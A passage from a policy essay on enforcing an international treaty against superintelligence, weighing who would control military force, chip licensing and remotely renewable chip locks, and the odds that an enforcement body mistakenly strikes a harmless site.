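| Its own, of medium strength | No | Yes | Whoever controls the body, against weak states |
| Borrowed from one great power | Only on its rival, at the risk of nuclear war | Yes | The lender |
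| Borrowed from both great powers | Not without both agreeing | Yes | Both lenders together |

Safeguards like Clark and Sohn's national quotas would make a coup harder in the cases in the first two rows, but they would not stop a majority that had lawfully voted for a bad war.

MIRI's November draft comes closest to the last row, though it also lets either the United States or China act alone. Together, the two countries accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending in 2024, according to SIPRI. If they agreed to use an AI treaty against the rest of the world, say to keep India or Brazil from ever developing an AI industry, no other group of countries could easily stop them. The argument about concentrated force then applies to them even without an international army.

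For now, the rivalry between the two great powers partly protects other countries. Each would probably object if the other tried to use the treaty to gain territory or allies. The protection is weakest where their interests coincide, as they do in keeping new competitors out of AI, which would benefit both. The great powers would still own the bombers even if a larger council gave those competitors a vote.

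### Power over chips

A body that controlled AI chips might be able to coerce governments without soldiers. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, shows how this can work. In March 2022 it disconnected seven Russian banks, which made it much harder for them to do business abroad. But SWIFT did this because the European Union had ordered it to, and Belgium could have punished it for refusing.

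A body that only licensed new chips would similarly rely on others for its power. It could refuse to let a country buy any, but it would depend on the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands, which control the supply, to obey its decisions. The United States or China could probably override the body by putting enough pressure on those governments.

The chip locks that Scher and colleagues suggest would give the body more independence. If it alone controlled the renewals, it could shut down a forbidden training run in hours without hurting anyone directly. It could also threaten a country's banks, hospitals and armed forces, all of which may depend on AI by then. A corrupt official could use that threat to win a trade dispute or change an election result. A large country could eventually learn to remove the locks or make its own chips, but a small one might have to give in.

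Dividing the keys would help. Bostrom suggests something similar for surveillance, where a system would operate only if several independent parties allowed it. Suppose seven countries hold keys and a chip keeps running as long as any four of them renew its permission. Shutting it down would then take four refusals, or three if five renewals were required. Requiring fewer renewals better protects innocent countries from blackmail but makes it easier for a violator's friends to keep its chips running, so the designers would have to decide which risk worried them more.

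The body should also not keep the chips it confiscates. If a warehouse of 200,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 percent of the total assumed in an earlier example, were turned into a data center, the chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. The officials in charge of preventing superintelligence would then have most of what they needed to try to build it. Shredding the chips in front of witnesses would remove the temptation.

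### A war by mistake

Even a body run by honest and cautious people could start a war by bombing the wrong building. The concentration argument doesn't cover this danger, because it depends on somebody eventually wanting to misuse the force.

The United States has made serious targeting errors despite having far more experience than a new agency would. In August 1998 it fired missiles at a medicine factory in Sudan and destroyed it. Officials had linked the factory to chemical weapons on evidence that later looked weak. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. American officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby but had the wrong location for it. The Chinese government did not accept the explanation, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China.

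Neither mistake led to a war. Sudan was too weak to fight one, and China had much less to gain from retaliating in 1999 than it might today. The embassy was also in a third country. If the bombs had hit a research center near Shanghai and killed its engineers, Chinese leaders would have been under far more pressure to respond.

A body enforcing a long ban would need to be extraordinarily accurate, because even a small error rate adds up. Suppose it investigates 100 harmless sites a year and has a 1 percent chance of wrongly ordering a strike on each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Reducing the error rate to 0.1 percent lowers the yearly chance to about 10 percent, but the chance over a decade is still about 63 percent.

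The enforcement body could be more accurate if a second team, with no part in the investigation, had to review the evidence, and if the accused country could pause enforcement by admitting inspectors. The delay is acceptable for a small site but less so for a very large one that could finish its work within days. Cutting off chips or power before using force would also make errors less harmful, because a data center disabled by mistake can be switched back on.

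The consequences of a mistaken strike depend partly on who owns the weapons. If the body mistakenly struck China with a borrowed American bomber, China would blame the United States and might not believe that anyone else had given the order. If the body used its own bomber, China would have no cities or territory of the body's to retaliate against, so it might attack the country that hosted the base. Governments would have to accept that risk before hosting the body's weapons, and the safest places for its bases would be countries that no nuclear power would dare to attack.
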